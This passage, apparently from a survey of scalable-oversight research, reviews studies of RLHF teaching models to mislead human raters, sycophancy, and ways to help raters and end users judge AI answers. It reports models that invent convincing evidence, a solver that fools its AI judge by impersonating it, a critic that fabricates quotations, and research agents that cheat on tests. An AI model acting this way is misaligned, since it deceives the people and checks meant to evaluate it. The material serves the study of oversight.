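The effect of errors also depends on which comparisons they affect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a public set of human preferences before training reward models on it. Random swaps weakened the reward signal gradually, halving it when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs that the reward model scored as closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. This is a problem because people presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls. The usual quality check, a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences, would not reveal much of the damage. With 10% of labels swapped at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy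 fell by only 0.9 points.

### Testing the claim on people

This shows that training can amplify a consistent mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to test whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at fooling people.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether the answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic, easily computed proxy for the human reward. Training can optimize only this proxy, and they wanted to know whether the human reward would rise with it while the true reward stayed the same.

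One task used questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues had used in their sandwiching trial. The model, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of it with different reward models. One used a "task-specific" reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The other used a "general" reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

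The other task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them, but it earned the training reward if it passed the two easiest. This reward was similar to how the evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward matched their verdicts nearly as well as they matched one another's.

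Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers about texts. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer, with access to the text, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

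| | Texts, task-specific reward | Texts, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

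Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Laziness cannot explain it either, because the evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the others. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The outputs suggest how this happened. The starting model sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's.

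As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed training reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this study. When the researchers reran the general-reward version of the text task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They went through the code to find out why.

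The code cut each text off after a few hundred tokens, although the texts average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened versions still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for 86–88% of the examples. The reward model received none of the text, only the question, the two options and the argument.

The model therefore usually couldn't find out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. *J* was probably close to zero. Right and wrong answers earned about the same reward, so the model could increase its reward mainly by making its arguments sound more convincing.

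Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, so the improvement is large on either measure. The training reward rose along with accuracy.

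They also kept the new model and prompts but removed the full texts again. Accuracy then stayed near chance, which confirms that the model needed the text to learn anything useful. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but that didn't happen here. So the missing text cannot fully explain the original result, and the older model or its prompts may have contributed.

The original authors replied that these limits were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable point, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But a rushed rater who skims the text will still catch some wrong answers, while a reward model without the text can score an argument only on how it sounds. The paper also presented its set-up as standard RLHF and mentioned neither limit, so readers could not judge how realistic it was.

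The critics' evidence has gaps too, as they acknowledge. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward or the training on programs. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and they did not test how often people would believe them. The result for programs may also be more reliable, since the code cut off only about a third of the programming problems, though a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

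Both sides accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this is clearly true in theory and has happened in products trained on users' reactions, most famously OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. They question how strong the incentive is when a developer trains on the judgements of paid raters who have the information they need. Wen and colleagues showed that people can become worse at judging a model after it has trained on a reward based on poor information. Their figure of 24 points does not estimate the size of the effect under ordinary rater feedback, which remains unknown.

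### Later tests

Other researchers have since found related effects in different settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. This supports the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but the comparison only counts misleading phrases and doesn't measure whether they led people to make worse decisions.

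Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested existing reward models for a consistent error. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When they generated several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the formula predicts. The results also show that reward models usually favor correcting the user, at least on questions like these. Selecting replies this way did not change any weights, but a model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

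*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct answer to the complaint about missing information, because its judge saw the whole problem. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of such problems itself. In the comparison run, which left out the debate training the paper studies as a remedy, accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

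Averaging eight separate verdicts for each reward did not stop the model from fooling the judge, because averaging reduces random variation but not a weakness that affects all eight verdicts. The model found such a weakness by adding remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. A person would probably reject a solution that announces its own acceptance, so the experiment is better evidence about AI judges than about human raters.

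None of these studies repeats the human experiment with a properly informed model and reward model. That experiment would need few resources by the standards of a large developer. Each of the critics' corrected runs took about three days on eight graphics processors, and the original human study took 150 hours.

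## Building a training signal when raters cannot judge unaided

Suppose a developer discovers that its raters keep approving the confident story about the liver. It could leave dosing questions out of training, pay pharmacists to rate every one, or give its ordinary raters some help. Help is often the only affordable option, and the procedure for finding out whether it works is much the same whatever form it takes:

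1. The developer asks raters to judge answers that already have gold labels. For dosing questions, these might come from specialist pharmacists who look up every figure.
2. It compares the verdicts with the gold labels and looks for kinds of answer that many raters get wrong in the same way.
3. It picks a form of help for those answers, such as quotations from a reference work or a critique by another model.
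4. It repeats the measurement with the help in place, paying particular attention to answers where the helper itself is wrong.
5. It trains a model on the new labels.
6. It tests the trained model on fresh questions, with gold labels that the raters never supplied and that played no part in training.

Many studies of rater assistance, in which raters get AI help while they judge, don't train a model on the resulting labels. They can show that the labels improved, but better labels don't guarantee a better model, because the help may miss the persuasive errors that training amplifies.

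The procedure also assumes that somebody can produce gold labels. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't a heart disease. Suppose each question has *K* options, and a specialist checks one option, picked at random, and rejects it. An AI system that answers correctly always avoids the rejected option. A system that answers wrongly avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because the specialist could have rejected any of the *K* − 1 wrong options. If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option, its accuracy *A* is

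*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and a *q* of 90%, the accuracy is 70%. At that accuracy, a developer needs nearly four times as many of these labels to get an estimate as precise as one from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between designs for AI agents, so it can guide development as well as testing.

The main methods differ in what they show the evaluator and in what they pass on to training.

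| Method | What the evaluator sees | What enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The answer, with search results and quotations | The rater's verdict |
| Critique | The answer, with a model's account of its flaws | The rater's verdict |
| Debate | The answer, with arguments from opposing models | The judge's verdict, as a reward for the debaters |
| Routing by confidence | Only the items on which an AI rater is unsure | People's verdicts on those items and the AI's on the rest |
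| Weak-to-strong training | The task, which a weaker model labels | The weaker model's labels, sometimes after filtering |

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues followed the first four steps in unusual detail, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers recruited the raters who needed help through Prolific, a website for finding online study participants, and did not select them for skill at checking facts.

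The team also trained a version of Gemini as an AI rater. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well.

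The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, which accounts for the overall gain of about 1.6 points (14.6% of 10.8). Routing therefore helps only if the AI's confidence picks out the cases where people do better. A developer could also route by other signals, such as a detector that looks for signs of lying inside the model. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

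People then received the AI's search results and quotations for the doubtful sentences. Their majority vote on those sentences was 84.5% accurate, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

These figures imply that the AI rater made about 125 errors in the 1,638 sentences it labelled alone, while the assisted raters made about 43. So roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences where the AI was fairly confident, and no person checked them. If those errors have something in common, they are the consistent kind that training can spread.

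### Ten ways to help a rater

Before settling on quotations, Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. This table covers the 280 doubtful sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
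|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | Worse |
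| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two other combinations, without a verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

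Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but raters relied on it too much when the AI was wrong. The overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that these raters judged only about 45% of sentences correctly when the AI was wrong, which is worse than chance. The interface included several warnings that the AI's output could mislead them.

Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations work because they give people the results of the AI's search without its conclusion. The AI can find the right page and still misread it. In the dosing case, the rater would see the line from the reference that says the kidneys clear the drug, rather than a paragraph explaining why the full dose is fine. Routing makes this more important because it sends people the cases where the AI's conclusion is least reliable.

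The verdict alone did not cause clear over-reliance, but the verdict with a confidence score did, even though the score was low for all these sentences. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a low score to make people more cautious. But the result for the verdict alone was close to statistical significance, so the difference between the two may not mean much.

The opposing outputs neither helped nor harmed, and Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored them. The outputs were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

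Raters still over-relied on the reasoning and verdicts when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The bonus also made the advantage of quotations over no help smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with its confidence score now reduced overall accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

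The 91.3% figure may partly reflect practice, because people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the one that produced it. In the later round, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quotations. The benefit of routing held up across rounds, but the evidence that quotations help comes from less experienced raters.

A developer would therefore have to keep measuring its raters' performance. An aid that helped new recruits in January might do nothing by June, or make their judgments worse. Professional raters also get much more practice than people who join an online study for a few hours.

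Most importantly, the study measured the quality of labels, and nobody trained a model on them. Raising label accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3% removes more than a quarter of the wrong labels, but the effect on a trained model depends on which errors were removed, and that is still unknown.

### Knowing the model's answer

Raters often have an opinion about a model before they judge it, and they can hardly avoid seeing the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two studies of this problem for their paper *Confirmation bias*, named after people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

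In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered three of the four correctly. Participants guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

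Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments had no significant benefit overall. It seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, though that comparison was unplanned.

The second study gave people better conditions. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

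After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In the same way, a rater checking the antibiotic answer could easily confirm the drug's name, its use and its standard adult dose, and then trust the one claim that was false.

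The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that the list didn't help. Ten other people did the same research without any AI answer and also scored 73%, so seeing the model's answer did not clearly make people less accurate. Two of those ten outscored all 106 participants in the main study. The list was also rather poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

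The researchers tried to teach GPT-4o the best performers' methods. They trained it on 72 records of how the top two had researched their answers, then had it generate similar research for 362 new questions. The result was no better than asking GPT-4o directly.

They also reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of them answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, and becomes less useful as the model's knowledge grows. But people may have asked more about harder questions, which would also explain the pattern, and the strategy doesn't account for the gains on the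 long stories. Even so, a test of rater assistance should report what raters would have scored by always agreeing with the model.

### Critiques

A critique points the rater to a specific point in the answer rather than giving her a full case for or against it. For example, she might read, "The answer says the liver clears this drug, but the reference lists the kidneys." She can check that in a minute, and her verdict, not the critique, becomes the label.

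*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces this method to 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models improve. According to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT, a later OpenAI model that criticises code, could not outperform the AI alone.

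Critiques can also make raters agree more without making their ratings more accurate. In a very small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the raters' attention to the points that mattered, or it may have anchored their scores to its assessment. A developer who judged labels by how often raters agree would see either effect as an improvement.

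People can write the critiques instead. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators criticised video descriptions, and a model used their comments to write the final versions. A vague comment would not lead to a correct description, so annotators had to find every error and explain how to fix it.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method that rewards whichever model convinces a human judge. Its appeal is clearest in a board game, where nobody can examine every continuation from a complicated position, but anyone who knows the rules can watch two excellent players finish the game and see who wins.

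*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the mathematical version of debate. If the judge can check only short arguments, a single argument from one side lets her confirm answers to a limited class of problems, and each further exchange extends that class. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes. This result assumes ideal debaters and a judge who checks the final step correctly. The paper argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, since real models have to learn their behaviour from data.

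Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate helped judges who could not see the story a question was about, because the debaters quoted from it. It helped less when judges could read the story themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding information, as with Jain and colleagues' quotations, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution alone. They scored the judge on how well it recognised right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no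 difference for the other two.

Where debate helped, it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points without much change in false alarms. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The other judges tended to just summarise them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

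### Training on a debate

Kenton and colleagues' solver had learned to fool its judge by impersonating it, but they also ran a version of the experiment with a critic, in which one model learned both the solver's and the critic's roles. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so each gained only at the other's expense. The researchers used the correct answers to the mathematics problems only to measure progress.

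| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without it. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so needs a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment.

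The critic also learned bad habits. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They prompted it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for getting solutions rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, which suggests that rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues' one-off judgements could show.

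Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF does with human raters. The solver learned to exploit that judge even faster.

This is the best evidence in favour of debate as a training signal, though it covers one family of models and only problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved accuracy, but that its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Neither experiment used human judges. In the dosing case, a long critique might impress a tired rater more than it would a model, or the rater might skip it.

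### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, gives the evaluator no help at all. A weak model labels the data, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers check whether the student outperforms its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues found that weak supervision could bring out abilities that the strong model already had. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

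PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's random errors mostly average out. Consistent errors do not, so *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) locates the danger in the teacher's blind spots, where the student can become confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to remove bad labels before training, using a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity which labels are correct. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained only on the labels predicted to be correct did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels. Developers cannot read a human rater's internal activity,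 so they would need another way to decide which of the rater's labels to keep.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

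One of the agents' methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own predictions, and trains the strong model on the result. It then repeats the process with the improved model. This method alone achieved a PGR of 0.78.

The 0.97 should be read with caution. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw their score on the test data each time, so the correct labels guided their search even though they were hidden. Transfer to other tasks is a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the improvement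 was half a point, which could have been chance. The team attributes this to the simple way it measured the model's leanings and thinks a better measure might work.

### Do people have to stay involved?

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep human raters, even though their AI rater was already better on most sentences. People may still know things the AI doesn't, and it is harder to produce an answer that fools both. AI raters might one day sabotage the ratings, whereas institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. And human values change, so people will have to keep saying what they want.

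In a comment on the researchers' blog post, a reader challenged the argument about values. The reader argued that people are inconsistent and that trying to make them more accurate won't fix that, so it would be better for AI to learn an account of human values that allows for the inconsistency. The reader added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict the committee's decisions. The committee would then not need to meet, which might even be safer, because an AI could manipulate its members if they met.

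Jain and colleagues accepted that such predictions could change how much people take part in training and monitoring. But they still held that something counts as a human value only if people actually endorse it, and the two sides left the disagreement unresolved.

The objection is stronger against human labelling than against human testing. If an AI can predict the committee's decisions, its predictions could replace most of the labels. But a developer would still have to check their accuracy, and the obvious way is to convene the committee occasionally and compare. The predictions would also need checking on new kinds of question, where past decisions are the least reliable guide.

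*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that trained models to correct known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Guidance from experienced human researchers did not improve the agents' results. In an early trial, training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples brought its scores on ten such faults close to those of the released model. But the faults were already well understood, and the agents had a way to measure them.

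The agents in the weak-to-strong study also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student model choose that answer and ignore the teacher model. Another ran code against tests to get the correct labels. Anthropic disqualified these attempts and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. It thinks designing trustworthy evaluations, more than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

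## Building and testing an aid for end users

A developer can train its raters, test them against gold labels and stop hiring the ones who do badly, but it can't do any of this with the nurse. She has no gold label for the dose on her screen, nobody has taught her how this model tends to fail, and she may have only a minute to decide. If the dose is wrong, she may not find out until the patient gets worse.

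Unlike a rater, she has a stake in the answer, and she knows the patient. She may know, for instance, that his dialysis stopped last night, which nobody told the model. A good aid uses what she knows. A note that the dose assumes normal kidney function would let her catch the error in seconds, whereas three paragraphs defending the dose probably wouldn't.

### What people do without an aid

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people follow a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They used seven puzzles from a test of reflective thinking, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

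In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Participants who had access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

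Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% probably overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop of about 14 points in accuracy is a better guide to the harm, though it includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. "Surrender" is also a strong word for what the experiment measured, because someone who thought hard about the chatbot's reasoning but missed the flaw still counts as having surrendered.

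In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. With unlimited time, participants followed 80.3% of correct advice and 74.6% of wrong advice. Under the time limit, they followed 67.4% of correct advice and 72.3% of wrong advice. The time limit did not affect how well people told correct advice from wrong advice to a statistically significant degree, and they were not good at it in either condition.

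The third experiment, with 450 participants, had more encouraging results. Some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice less often than the others (57.7% compared with 80.0%) and correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). People can therefore reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. However, the experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Immediate feedback is also rare in some real settings, such as when a nurse gives a dose.

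Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and give AI predictions too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly for this reason.

Psychologists studied these problems long before chatbots. Mosier and Skitka wrote about automation bias in 1996. Research on it distinguishes errors of commission, such as following a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. An aid that flags errors can cause errors of omission if users treat unflagged answers as safe.

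### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its results are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

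People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination did better than the better of the two when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46) and worse when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* adds that teams showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content, and that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

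*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI, and the pattern was much the same as in the 2022–23 result. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

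In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because the experiments it covered gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

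When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, people and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its range of uncertainty includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly once people have learned when to believe them. No study in the set varied feedback on purpose, so something else about the experiments may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave's third experiment did vary feedback and had a similar result, but it combined the feedback with the added payments.

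These results mean that as the model gets better at dosing, the nurse's checking could start to make the final decisions worse on average than the model's own. Her main advantage is that she has the patient's chart, and an experiment in which people know nothing that the AI doesn't would miss this. But a trial of an aid, like a test of rater assistance, should still include the score someone would get by following every answer the model gives.

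### Warnings

A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If it works at all, it works by making people pause. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a warning with two other aids. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time by design.

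One group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlighting on the words where the model had low confidence, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers only cases from the logic questions in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
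|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a warning | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Surprisingly, the warning was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. But it did not clearly improve this ratio for the jars, and it did not make people's final answers to the logic questions significantly more accurate. Across all four groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, slightly below the roughly 50% that participants would have scored by always following the advice. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would have scored 62.1%.

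Each person in the warning group saw the sentence only four times. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The small permanent notice under a chatbot's window has presumably already lost its effect on most users.

### Sources and explanations

Users can compare an answer with sources, which the model didn't write. They can also follow the argument in an explanation, but that helps only if they can spot a bad argument.

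In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer eight difficult questions each, all with two possible answers. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions. Depending on the question, Theta gave only its answer or added a paragraph of explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, or both.

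| What Theta gave | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute values. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is rare.

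However, most participants did not read the sources. Of the 308, 189 never clicked a link, and the group as a whole clicked one on only about a quarter of the questions that had any. Some wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were all real, but such trust would be a problem with a model that cites irrelevant or invented pages.

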